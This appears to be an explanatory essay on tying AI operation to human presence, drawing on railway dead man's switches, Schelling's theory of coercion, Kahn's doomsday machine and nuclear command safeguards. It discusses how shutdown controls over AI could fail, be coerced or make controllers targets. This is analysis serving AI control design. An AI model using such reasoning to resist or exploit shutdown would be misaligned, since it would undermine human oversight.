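# Tying AI operation to human presence: when it makes AI safer and when it becomes a threat

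## What is a shutdown dependency, and how can it become a threat?

A dead man's switch is a control that takes effect when the person operating a machine stops operating it. The best-known example is the pedal in a train driver's cab. According to *Safety driving circuit or the dead man's handle*, by the freight railway Rail Cargo, the company's drivers stand on a pedal throughout the journey and briefly release it every 30 seconds, or press a lever at the same interval. If a driver fails to do this in time, a warning sounds. If the driver still doesn't respond, the train brakes automatically.

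An AI system could likewise run only while the people in charge of it kept confirming that they were still there and still wanted it to run. A shutdown dependency is any arrangement like this, in which a system stops, wholly or partly, unless its controller keeps authorising it.

A mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) offers one reason to want such a dependency. It treats humans and AI systems as two populations that affect each other's growth, and it subjects the AI population to repeated shocks. If only humans can restore AI systems after a shock, and fewer humans can restore less, an AI population that harms humans weakens its own ability to recover. It then shrinks relative to the human population and does less harm, so human numbers in the model never fall to zero. This protection is lost if AI can restore itself and keep growing without human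 help, because human decline then no longer holds it back. The model also considers only how many people are left to do the repairs, while most of the trouble with shutdown dependencies comes from relying on a particular person, as a dead man's switch does.

### The parts of a dead man's switch

Every such mechanism has a controller, a presence signal, a test for the loss of that signal, a delay and a loss response.

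The controller is the person, group or office whose continued authority the system requires. On a train, this is the driver. A group may need a quorum, meaning that a set number of authorised people, such as three of five, must agree before an action is valid.

The presence signal is the repeated message or action that the controller uses to show they are still in charge. Software engineers call it a heartbeat. Railways use two kinds. The Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Standard for Driver Safety Systems* (2005) defines a deadman device as one that reacts if "a continuous input required of the Driver is interrupted", and a vigilance system as one that reacts if a separate input fails to arrive within a set time. Many trains have both, because a dead driver's weight can hold a pedal down. Ordinary work can also serve as the signal. In the US, where vigilance devices on locomotives are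 called alerters, the federal rule (reproduced by FindLaw) says that a driver resets the timer by moving the throttle or brake handle, or by sounding the horn or bell.

The test for loss can be very simple. On older British railcars, the driver held down the throttle handle, which closed an electrical contact and kept a valve shut. Letting go cut the current and opened the valve, and air flowed into a small chamber until the pressure there triggered the brakes. A broken wire would have had the same effect, because the circuit detected only the current, and its designers took a loss of current to mean that the driver was gone. Every test of this type detects that a signal has stopped, and someone has decided in advance how to interpret that.

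The delay gives a distracted controller time to answer. *Drivers Safety Device*, a description of the equipment, puts it at 5 to 7 seconds on the British railcars, which was the time air took to build up pressure in the chamber. For a freight driver working alone, ARTC prescribes a light after 40 seconds without input, a sound after 50 and the emergency brake after 60, and the brake can't be released before 90. The American rule sets the interval before the alarm, in seconds, at 2,400 divided by the speed in miles per hour, give or take ten seconds, which gives 40 seconds at 60 miles per hour and 80 seconds at 30. In both cases the train covers about two-thirds of a mile, so the formula in effect limits how far a train may travel before the alarm. The longest safe delay depends on how fast the unattended machine does damage, and the shortest workable one depends on how often a healthy controller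 fails to respond for some innocent reason.

### Stop, carry on, hand over, act

The loss response is what the system does when the presence signal ends. There are four basic possibilities.

Under a rule set out in FindLaw's *Automated monitoring*, the brakes on American passenger trains apply automatically if the driver loses proper contact with the deadman control.

It can carry on. Basic cruise control holds a car at its set speed whether or not the driver is awake.

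A shutdown dependency can hand over authority to someone else. Google lets account holders name a person who will gain access to their data if they leave the account unused for some months. In the military version, called predelegation, a leader authorizes subordinates in advance to act if the leader cannot be reached. Its main purpose is to reduce the effect of decapitation, an attack meant to disable a state or a force by killing its leaders or cutting them off.

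The system can also respond to the controller's absence by doing something it would not otherwise have done. The US Strategic Air Command developed a device for its nuclear bombers that, once armed, would detonate the weapons on board if the aircraft sank below a set altitude, as it would if an enemy had shot it down. The Soviet Union's Perimeter, a system for ordering nuclear retaliation after the leadership had been destroyed, is another example.

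Engineers call a mechanism fail-safe if a failure or loss of control leads to the least dangerous state. ARTC applies this to trains by requiring, wherever possible, that the safety system be working before the train can start and that any irregularity in its operation while the train is moving trigger the emergency brake. In a fail-deadly mechanism, a failure or loss of control triggers harm, usually to deter an attack. Both mechanisms may use the same hardware. When a hand releases a spring-loaded switch, the switch can either break a circuit or complete one that sets off a bomb.

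Railway rules give some reason to doubt that the four responses can be ranked by danger, with "stop" as the safest and "act" as the deadliest. Under the American passenger rule, a train whose deadman control fails en route may continue to the next terminal if a second qualified person rides in the cab or the driver stays in constant contact with another crew member. A stationary train has drawbacks too, and the regulators preferred a substitute controller to an indefinite stop.

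### When a loss response can coerce

Coercion means threatening harm to stop someone from acting (deterrence) or to make them act, which the economist Thomas Schelling named compellence. His account of how threats work provides most of what is needed to tell a safety device from a weapon used for coercion.

The loss response has to hurt someone other than the person making the threat. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguishes brute force, which people use to take what they want, from the power to hurt, which gains nothing directly and works only because the victim wants to avoid pain. Schelling calls hostages "the power to hurt in its purest form".

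The victim must also be able to avoid the harm by complying. Schelling observes that certain death may stun a person, but it leaves no choice for a threat to influence. Every threat therefore needs an assurance, spoken or not, that the harm won't happen if the victim complies.

The victim must also know that the mechanism exists, what conduct triggers it, and what conduct avoids triggering it. A secret mechanism can do terrible damage, but it can't influence anyone's decisions beforehand.

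Finally, the threatener must be unable to cancel the response easily. This makes the mechanism a commitment device, a way of removing or penalising one's own later choices so that others believe a promise or a threat. In *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of the same book, Schelling retells a scene from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*. A chemist walks unharmed past the London police with explosive in his jacket and one hand on a rubber ball that would set it off. His safety depends entirely on their belief that he would squeeze the ball. If the device had been built to go off when he let go, his safety would have depended much less on what they believed he would choose to do.

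The last requirement is in tension with the need for an assurance, because the threatener must be able to withhold the harm if the victim complies but not if the victim refuses. A dead man's switch meets both conditions when the aim is to deter an attack on the controller. The signal prevents the harm while the controller lives, and nobody is left to call it off once the controller is dead. The switch works less well for compellence, because a controller who goes silent and demands payment can resume the signal at any moment. The victims know this, so they may wait.

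Waiting is a good response to a shutdown only if the shutdown does little harm in the meantime. Schelling's examples include landlords who turn off the water and electricity instead of evicting a tenant, and let the discomfort build. In June 1945, President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley in northern Italy. The army depended entirely on those supplies, and Schelling writes that the message "brought results". In both cases, the pressure came from cutting off, or threatening to cut off, something the other side could not do without, and it required no automatic mechanism or destructive act.

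### One switch in two settings

CPSC's *Requirements for Walk-Behind Power Lawn Mowers* summarises the US safety standard, which requires the blade to stop within three seconds after the operator lets go of the controls. Regulators wanted to reduce cuts and amputations. The operator can't use this mechanism to coerce anyone, because nobody else suffers when the blade stops. This would still be true if the operator told the whole street about the mechanism and protected it from tampering.

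Now suppose that a town connects the same switch to its water pumps, so that they run only while the superintendent keeps pressing a button. A stop now harms the townspeople, who can avoid it by keeping the superintendent alive, in office and content. If they know about the switch, and if nobody else can restart the pumps, every condition for coercion holds. The superintendent may never have wanted this power, which comes from connecting the switch to the pumps. An engineer looking only at the switch would still call it fail-safe, because the presence signal and the loss response are unchanged.

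A power failure in Richmond, Virginia, in January 2025 shows how much harm a stop of this kind can do, although nobody there had made a threat. A winter storm cut the power to the city's water treatment plant at about 5:45 in the morning, and the switch that should have brought in a backup supply failed. The Virginia Department of Health's *Comprehensive Waterworks Evaluation and Cost Estimate* (2025) reconstructs what followed. The plant had no power for about an hour and 20 minutes. Water kept running through the filters by gravity, filled the tank below and flooded the underground rooms that held the pumps and electrical equipment. Battery-powered controls should have closed the valves but did not. Normal production returned only on 9 January, and the city told residents to boil their water until 11 January. Across five localities, hundreds of thousands of people had no running water or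 were under boil-water advice, according to Axios' *Timeline* (2025).

Eighty minutes without power led to five days of disruption. One reason is that only part of the system stopped. The pumps shut down while the water kept flowing, and the combination did more damage than either would have done alone. A shutdown is safe only if someone has designed it and checked that it works. The engineers blamed the crisis on the utility's failure to test the battery system that was supposed to make a power cut harmless.

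Hostage value is the loss that other people would suffer from a shutdown before they could replace or restart the system. A mower has almost none, while a waterworks has a great deal. The amount for a waterworks depends on how many people drink from it, how much water the town has stored, and how fast its engineers can restart the plant. A town with a second, independent plant would lose little if the superintendent's switch shut down the first.

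"Off", then, is a safe state only if it does not badly hurt anyone, and that can change while the machine stays the same. An AI system that drafts letters resembles the mower, but if a hospital or a power grid comes to rely on it, it resembles the pumps, even if nobody has changed its code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how human control might fail, describes how an organisation may keep the authority to shut an AI system down and yet have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. Such an organisation would hesitate to shut the system down, and it would have a lot to lose if somebody else could do so.

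### Target, shield or hostage-taker

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency who had leaked many of its secrets, was reported to have arranged for more files to be released if he came to serious harm. Techdirt's *Snowden's 'Dead Man's Switch' May Just Make Him A Bigger Target* (2013) recounts that the journalist Glenn Greenwald described this as a way to ensure that nobody in the US government had an incentive to kill Snowden. The security specialist Bruce Schneier thought the plan might put Snowden in more danger. Schneier would have worried more about people who wanted the files published, since they could now get them released by killing Snowden.

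Both arguments hold because they concern different parties. Release of the documents would have hurt the US government and pleased its rivals, so the switch gave the government a reason to keep Snowden alive and its rivals a reason to kill him. One commenter on Schneier's post, *Snowden's Dead Man's Switch* (2013), pointed out that Washington would now have to spend resources on keeping Snowden alive. Another noted that, if captured, he could trade the switch for a lighter sentence.

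If an AI system stops when its controllers vanish, an enemy who wants it off has a reason to remove them, while people who depend on it have a reason to guard them, and perhaps to obey them. Whether the controllers become targets, shields or hostage-takers depends on what the system does when their signal ends and who is harmed as a result. The designer has to choose both so that losing the controllers makes the AI safer without giving anyone a threat to use.

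## Why can an automatic response make a threat more believable?

A dead man's switch operates without anyone having to decide anything. This saves time on a train, and in a threat it also removes the decision to follow through, which is the step the other side is most likely to doubt.

Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but Schelling had heard French people doubt that American missiles would strike Russia if Russia attacked France. People expect a country to defend its own territory. But to defend an ally, an American president would have had to start a nuclear exchange that could destroy American cities, and Soviet leaders could see that.

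The threat looks even weaker when the time comes to carry it out, because the attack has already happened and a counterattack can't reverse it. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, made this point in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). According to John Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010), a compendium of Kahn's work, Kahn thought that a president whose anger had cooled might find it more sensible to make the best of a bad situation than to take revenge. An attacker who expects this will take the threat less seriously, however many weapons the defender has.

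The harm a threatener would suffer by carrying out a threat matters only because it makes the threat hard to believe. Trucks stop for pedestrians who walk out in front of them, even though the pedestrians would be hurt far more in a collision. One way to be believed is to seem reckless. In 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to hold Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically", and his colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus. Schelling granted that such performances could work, but doubted that a government which also had to look responsible could keep them up. He thought it would do better to put itself in a position where it had to react as it had threatened.

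### Throwing away the steering wheel

The standard model of this idea is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Collins notes in *Strategic moves and commitment* that the game has two equilibria, meaning outcomes that neither driver could improve by changing course alone. In each, one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Each driver would like to be the one who goes straight, but the rules don't determine which one does.

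A driver in a game of chicken can settle the game by pulling off the steering wheel and throwing it out of the window. The other driver must then swerve or crash, because the first car can no longer turn. Collins explains that this works only if the move is observable and irreversible. It fails if the other driver can't see it in the dark, or knows that the first driver keeps a spare wheel.

To illustrate how much commitment the trick requires, suppose that winning is worth 1, losing is worth −1, a crash is worth −10 to each driver, and both swerving is worth 0. If I think the other driver will go straight with probability *p*, then going straight is worth 1 − 11*p* to me on average, and swerving is worth −*p*. Swerving is better once *p* exceeds 10%, so the trick can work even if I'm far from certain that the other driver will go straight.

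Generals have long used the same device. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so it no longer matters to the enemy whether the army would prefer to run. Schelling borrows the term "last clear chance" from accident law for the point at which only one party can still prevent a collision. If both sides dread the collision, the advantage often goes to the side that has set things up the way it wants and left the last clear chance to the other. Protesters who lie down in front of a bulldozer rely on this. Once the bulldozer can stop faster than they can get out of its way, only its driver can prevent bloodshed.

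Governments have other ways to commit themselves to a threat. They can make it in public, so that backing down is humiliating, put their missiles on high alert, or give officers in the field permission to fire. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, two American political scientists, point out in *Delegating Destruction* (2026) that all of these leave the decision to a person, who may balk. A computer carries out its program however ruinous the result. Schwartz and Horowitz also accept that automation doesn't remove human choice entirely, since people must build the system, switch it on and, if its design allows, refrain from overriding it. An automatic response therefore moves the decision earlier, to a time when carrying on with the threat is easy and nobody has yet been hurt.

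### Leaving something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling described another solution, which he called "the threat that leaves something to chance". Suppose two mountaineers are roped together. If one threatens to jump unless the other gives way, the other has good reason not to believe it, because both would die. But the first climber can move towards the edge, where either of them might slip. This threat is believable because the danger is real and the climber doesn't have to claim they would fall on purpose. The danger grows with every step, and the other climber can end it by giving in.

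In nuclear brinkmanship, a government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still take steps that make one more likely, and leave its rival to decide how much of that risk to bear.

Retaliation can deter an attacker even when it is unlikely. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 by seizing some territory and would lose 100 if the defender punished it. If the chance of punishment is *p*, the attacker can expect 10 − 100*p*. The attack is worth making if *p* is 5%, which gives an expected gain of 5, but not if *p* is 30%, which gives an expected loss of 20. The attacker breaks even at 10%, so if it puts the chance of punishment at 5%, the defender only has to raise that estimate above 10% to deter it.

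The greater the punishment, the less likely it needs to be to deter an attack. If the attacker stood to lose 1,000, any chance over 1% would be enough. Wohlstetter reports that Kahn thought a criminal might be better deterred by a small but certain punishment, and a nation by a small risk of utter destruction. The calculation assumes that the attacker weighs the odds calmly, which an attacker who is desperate or sure that the defender is bluffing may not do.

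Automation can raise *p* in two ways. It can make retaliation more likely by removing people who might be too frightened to carry it out, and it can make an accident more likely by removing people who might be sceptical enough to prevent one. Both possibilities frighten people, but they affect the threat very differently.

### Kahn's machine and its price

Kahn took automatic retaliation to its limit to show what was wrong with it. In a passage of his 1960 book that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), he imagined a $10 billion device whose only function was to kill everyone on Earth. It would sit deep underground, connected to a computer that read hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set off the device.

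According to Wohlstetter, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, hard to set off by accident, and controllable. The machine does very well on the first four. No attacker could hope to survive it or talk anyone out of using it, and its $10 billion cost was about a fifth of annual US defence spending in the mid-1960s, by Schelling's figure. Kahn wrote that, coding errors aside, it would seem the ideal way to deter a direct attack.

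The problem with Kahn's doomsday machine is control. Any deterrent may fail, and if this one did, it would kill too many people, with no chance for anyone to intervene. Kahn considered removing the computer and giving the trigger to the country's leaders, but still found the machine unacceptable. He did not believe that NATO or the United States would spend billions to give a few individuals the power of life and death over the whole world. He thought most decision-makers would rather run a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions that amounted to surrender, than buy such a machine. It would also threaten countries that had no part in the conflict.

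The exception he made for coding errors is a large one, because a machine that waits for decades has many chances to go wrong. If it has a 1% chance each year of going off for no good reason, its chance of getting through 20 years without a false activation is 0.99 to the 20th power, or about 82%. That leaves an 18% chance of a false activation. The 1% is invented and the true rate for any real system is unknown, but false alarms do happen. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up the chain, but an automatic system would have had no person to make that judgment.

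Kahn asked people to choose between a force that no enemy could destroy but that carried a 1% risk of accidental war, and one that was safe from accidents but that a clever enemy might defeat. Wohlstetter reports that most chose the second.

False activations also weaken the deterrent, because an enemy can't be sure that complying is safe if the machine may go off anyway. The attacker who faces a 30% chance of punishment expects to lose 20 by attacking. If a successful attack would also destroy the machine, the alternative is to stay at peace beside it. Over 20 years, that carries an 18% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 18, so peace is still slightly better. Over 25 years, the expected loss from peace rises to 22, and attacking now becomes the better choice. Kahn summed up this reasoning as "better a fearful end than an endless fear" and warned against driving an enemy to it.

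In a footnote, Schelling mentions a device at the opposite extreme from Kahn's. American tanks sent to control riots had trouble keeping crowds off because nobody believed the crews would run people over or open fire. The remedy was a fully automatic bumper that gave a mild electric shock. People believed the threat because the shock did so little damage that the device's owners had no reason to withhold it. An automatic response thus adds most to a threat when the harm would be terrible for the threatener too. If a controller would lose little by shutting down an AI system that other people need, they may believe his threat to do so even without machinery to enforce it.

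### Three experiments on a threat over Estonia

No state has openly used an automatic launch system to win a crisis, so history can't show whether the theory is right. Schwartz and Horowitz ran survey experiments instead. Their scenario is set in 2030, after the war in Ukraine has ended. Vladimir Putin is still in power, and Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain must help defend by treaty. Putin announces that Russia will fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

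Respondents then read one of two endings. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft, and a computer would have the final say. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirmed that Putin had given the order. The researchers asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, to measure whether the threat was credible. They also asked whether Britain should join in crossing it, to measure whether the threat worked.

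The first study had 800 UK adults and the second about 1,060. In the second, the researchers removed the sentences saying whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might have an override and the original wording could have exaggerated the effect. They kept the milder wording for the third study, of 117 members of the UK Parliament, and showed each MP both versions of the threat in random order to get more data from a small group.

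| Study | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Willingness to cross the line | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK adults, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | 20% strongly opposed with automation, 10.9% without | Over 13 points higher with automation |
| About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | Higher with automation | Lower with automation, but not statistically significant | Higher with automation |
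| 117 MPs, October 2024 | 39.1% with automation, 38.5% without; not significant | Support about 9 points lower with automation | 28.2% with automation, 26.3% without; not significant |

The exact percentages for MPs come from *Out of the Loop* (2025), an earlier version of the study. The published article, in the journal *International Organization*, puts credibility among MPs at about 39% in both cases.

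Members of the public found the automated threat more believable, including under the milder wording. It is less clear whether they were more willing to give in, because the effect was significant in the first study but not in the second. Even in the first study, 42% to 47% supported crossing the line, depending on the version they read.

The MPs' responses are harder to explain, because they thought Russia about equally likely to carry out either threat, yet fewer of them were willing to defy the automated one. The nine-percentage-point drop amounts to about ten people in a group of 117, or a shift of only 0.18 on the original seven-point scale. If the drop is real, automation didn't cause it by making nuclear use seem more likely, as the theory predicts. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar machine that nobody could negotiate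 with, and so more anxious to avoid the worst case. Or MPs may have thought that voters would forgive a retreat more readily if they could blame an unprecedented machine. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

Stating the nuclear threat explicitly raised MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use more than automating it did. In the earlier version, MPs also read a vaguer warning that didn't mention nuclear weapons, and put the chance at 34.3%. An explicit threat under Putin's control raised this by about four percentage points, and automation added roughly another half a point.

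In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 points if NATO crossed the line, and by over 13 points if NATO stayed behind it and the system simply made a mistake. Obeying the automated threat therefore reduced the perceived danger no more than obeying the human one, and a respondent who reasoned like the attacker in the worked example would have had no extra reason to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of accidents might help the threatener, because brinkmanship depends on a sense of danger. But it would help only if people thought that backing down would reduce the danger, perhaps because Russia would then switch the system off. The public's stronger opposition to crossing the line may have come partly from general alarm at the machine, since perceived credibility accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness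 to cross.

The researchers had also expected automation to provoke a backlash, raising support for military spending and lowering it for nuclear disarmament. But an automated threat had neither effect when compared with a threat under Putin's control. They think this is because any nuclear threat had already pushed opinion about as far as it would go. This is bad news, since it suggests that a state which had already decided to make a nuclear threat would face little extra foreign hostility for automating it.

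A survey can show how people react to a description. Respondents had no allies to consult and faced no time pressure or consequences for being wrong. Most importantly, they learned from the scenario that the machine existed and was switched on, which they would have to find out for themselves in a real crisis.

### Doubt, rivals and the missing negotiator

Schelling thought that if the United States could leave itself no choice about retaliating, and the Soviets understood this, it would never have to retaliate. "But it is hard to make it believed," he wrote, because the Soviets would go on expecting Washington to think again and find a way to give them what his children called "one more chance".

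Automating a threat doesn't obviously make it believable. An outsider can see that a bridge has burned, but not whether a computer is connected to real missiles or whether somebody can still turn it off. Schwartz and Horowitz expect a rival to judge a claim to have automated a response by the stakes, the country's technical ability and its leader's appetite for risk. The country making the threat could support the claim with a test, or with public and private statements. If little is at stake, the claim that a leader has handed a nuclear arsenal to a computer will sound unlikely.

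A rival need not be certain that the machine is real, however. Suppose that for the attacker from the earlier example, who holds back if the chance of punishment is above 10%, that chance is 30% with the machine and 5% without it. If the attacker thinks there is a one in five chance that the machine is real, the overall chance of punishment is exactly 10%, so any stronger suspicion is enough to deter. This makes bluffing attractive, since a state could get much of the benefit from a rumour without risking a false activation. But rivals can reason this way too, and suspecting a bluff makes them think the machine is less likely to be real.

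A doomsday machine also can't deter anyone who doesn't know it exists. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which borrowed Kahn's idea, the Soviet leader switches on such a machine before telling the world about it. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked with Kahn at RAND, recalls in a passage published by WTTW how a rogue American commander in the film sends off his bombers without authority and a single bomb triggers the machine. It has all the destructive power Kahn described, but it has deterred nobody. The rogue commander also shows that a government that knows about the machine and wants to obey may not control everyone whose actions could set it off.

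Both sides can also commit. Kahn illustrated this with what he called the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. Its owners would keep its computer supplied with information about world affairs and give it a list of everything the Soviet Union was forbidden to do. The machine would destroy the world if it detected a violation. Kahn wrote that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine, and each side would race to publish its list first. The lists would almost certainly conflict, since the first rule on each would probably forbid the other side to build a doomsday machine. This is like both drivers in a game of chicken throwing away their steering wheels at the same moment. Each side has a reason to hurry because committing first is an advantage, but a hurried government is more likely to make mistakes, and with such a machine they cannot be undone.

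A person who has made a threat can accept half of what they asked for, give the other side another day, or recognise that a plane has strayed off course. The Estonian machine would respond to whatever its sensors classified as a NATO launch. Pleading with it would be pointless, which is part of its coercive power, but this also rules out most of the ways in which crises end. The Greek commander Xenophon, whom Schelling cites, put his own men with their backs to a ravine to show that they would not retreat, but when he had to attack a hill, he left the defenders a way to escape. He could judge which tactic was called for and change his mind during the battle.

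A side that uses brinkmanship has to be able to step back once the other side gives in. Designers of an automatic system can allow this by choosing who may cancel the response and how long cancelling takes, but making the response easier to cancel makes the threat less convincing.

### Protecting a homeland or keeping a conquest

Kahn's two machines could have used the same bomb, computer and sensors. The first would act if nuclear weapons exploded on American soil, and the second if the Soviet Union broke any rule Washington set. To turn the first into the second, its owners would have had to give the computer better information about the world and change its list of triggers. They would not have had to change the bomb, so an enemy could not have told by looking at it which policy it served.

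Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, apply this argument to current policy. They regard the Soviet Union's Perimeter as fundamentally defensive because its purpose was to guarantee retaliation for a nuclear attack, but they worry that a state could use similar automation to protect something it had just stolen. In their Estonian scenario, Russia takes the territory and then turns on the automated system. NATO then has the last clear chance to avoid a nuclear war, but can take it only by letting Russia keep the territory. Russia could call this deterrence because it is asking NATO not to act, while NATO would experience it as compellence because it would have to abandon a promise to an ally.

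Sceptics can point to a good deal of history, but the cases all involved human decision-makers. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the incursion, and India fought back. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, whom Schwartz and Horowitz cite, found little evidence that nuclear weapons help with anything beyond self-defence, because threats to use them for gain are so hard to believe. If nuclear blackmail has failed because its targets doubted that a human would carry out the threat, then automation is meant to remove that doubt, and past failures are weaker evidence than they look.

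Kahn argued that the United States and the Soviet Union would not build doomsday machines, mainly because both were satisfied with the world as it was and had so much to lose. He was less confident about countries that might one day have advanced weapons and be willing to risk everything. An automatic threat is most useful to a government whose demands nobody would otherwise take seriously, which is seldom the case for a government defending its own territory.

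Schwartz and Horowitz propose international agreements to limit automation in nuclear command, but acknowledge that publicising how well automated threats work might win support for a ban or tempt states to build such systems. Britain, China, France and the United States have made some public commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but Russia has not. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on what it means or how to hold one another to it. A government could order an officer to approve whatever the computer recommended and still say that it had complied.

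## What happens when weapons cannot be used without their commander?

Kahn's machine would have killed everyone without an order from anybody. The safeguards that American engineers and officers have put on real nuclear weapons prevent their use unless the right person gives an order. This makes accidents and mutinies much less likely, but it may also let an enemy disable a whole nuclear force by killing the person who must give the order.

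### Always and never

A government wants its nuclear weapons always to work when the proper authority orders their use, even after a devastating attack, and never to go off by accident or on anyone else's orders. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, called this the always/never dilemma in his testimony to a US Senate committee, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Feaver, 2017). He showed why the two aims conflict using the example of predelegation, which gives lower-ranking officers advance authority and the means to fire. An enemy then can't prevent retaliation just by striking the capital, but a confused or disobedient officer can more easily fire without good cause.

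Engineers can quantify the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation. *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, limits the chance that a weapon detonates before it has received its enabling and arming signals. That chance must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a plane crash or similar accident. Nobody can calculate the probability that a general will be disloyal, so governments have to decide how far to trust their officers.

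Feaver calls the two basic choices assertive and delegative command. Under assertive command, political leaders keep the decision to fire to themselves and withhold the means of firing from their officers for as long as they can. Under delegative command, officers in the field have everything they need to fire, though they may be under strict orders not to.

Vipin Narang, also a political scientist, describes in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (2019) what happens to each type of force when orders from the centre stop. An assertive force fails safe, while a delegative one fails deadly. "Fail-deadly" means something weaker here than it did for Kahn's machine, because the surviving officers can still decide not to fire. Narang argues that every nuclear state delegates in the end, since somebody has to be able to launch, and that states differ mainly in when. China seems to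 wait as long as possible, perhaps until after suffering a nuclear strike. Pakistan, which fears defeat by a stronger Indian army, would probably delegate early in a crisis, and Narang suspects that North Korea would too.

### Locks, pairs and bombers that turned back

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. The idea arose from American concern that allies could use the weapons without permission. Around 1960, American inspectors at an airfield in West Germany found an aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to take off, with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked what he would do if the pilot tried to leave without permission, he said he would shoot the pilot, and the physicist Harold Agnew, one of the inspectors, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

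President Kennedy later stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies in Europe until there were plans to fit the weapons with PALs, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. American officials wanted the locks to stop an ally from seizing a weapon and to prevent what they called "a psychotic attempt to fire one".

The earliest locks took codes of three or four digits. Later ones take six or twelve, and disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Anyone who tries to cut around the lock also ruins the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory. Even so, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines the purpose of such measures as only to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use.

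If communications fail, a locked weapon stays locked unless someone on site has the code. When the code is in a safe beside the crew, the lock will stop a thief but hardly restrain the crew. Keeping the code only in the capital restrains everyone, but the loss of the capital could then leave hundreds of undamaged weapons that nobody can use.

The two-person rule, which guards against a different danger, requires at least two people with security clearance to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to an American nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. Launching a Titan II missile also took two people. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) explains that two keys had to turn at the same moment, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both.

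A two-key system requires both officers to take part in a launch, so if one of them dies, the other can't launch alone. This protects against treachery or a mistake by one officer, but not against the two acting together. If they lose radio contact with the capital, they can still launch as long as they have their keys and any codes they need.

Bombers could take off before anyone had decided whether to attack. *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, a top-secret 1958 paper since published by the State Department, describes the procedure, which the Air Force called Fail Safe. On warning of an attack, Strategic Air Command's bombers would fly towards their targets as far as a set point. Any crew that had not received the "go" word by then would turn round and fly home. The great advantage over missiles, which nobody could recall, was that a false alarm would waste only fuel. The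 chief of staff was confident enough in the procedure to order the command to launch its alert force automatically in an emergency.

Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* told the public that the go order was hard to fake because crews had to put it through several cross-checks. Later in 1958, the Air Force began keeping some armed bombers in the air around the clock. According to the National Security Archive, headquarters sent these crews frequent test messages that needed no answer, and a different message would have committed them to combat. The tests worked as a presence signal, and if all messages had stopped, the crews would have had no authority to attack.

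In trials, the go word reached 95% of the aircraft, so about five of every hundred bombers ordered to attack would have gone home. The Air Force treated this as a radio fault and expected to get close to 100%. But headquarters was intact during these trials. If an enemy had destroyed every transmitter before the order went out, the entire force would have gone home.

Officers who fear being left with weapons they cannot use may find ways around the controls. Feaver calls this the paradox of control. The more tightly leaders restrict their subordinates, the more reason the subordinates have to create workarounds, which the leaders may not know about. In one often-repeated story, which the Air Force has denied, the unlock code at American missile silos was set to eight zeros. A system may therefore not behave as its designers intended when its controller disappears.

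### Why an enemy would strike the commander first

One argument is that if the safeguards work perfectly and only one person can release the weapons, this arrangement invites an attack.

1. The weapons can't fire without an order from the commander.
2. If an enemy kills the commander, or cuts every link between the commander and the weapons, no order arrives.
3. The weapons then stay where they are, although the enemy hasn't touched any of them.
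4. A small attack on a few people and transmitters can therefore do the work of a huge one on silos, airfields and submarines.
5. The attack succeeds only if it comes before the order to fire, so an enemy who expects a war has a reason to start it, and to do so by surprise.

Feaver told the senators that a nuclear force should fail safe without failing "impotent". A force fails impotent if a fault leaves the country unable to use its weapons. Rivals who expect this have a powerful incentive to strike early in a crisis.

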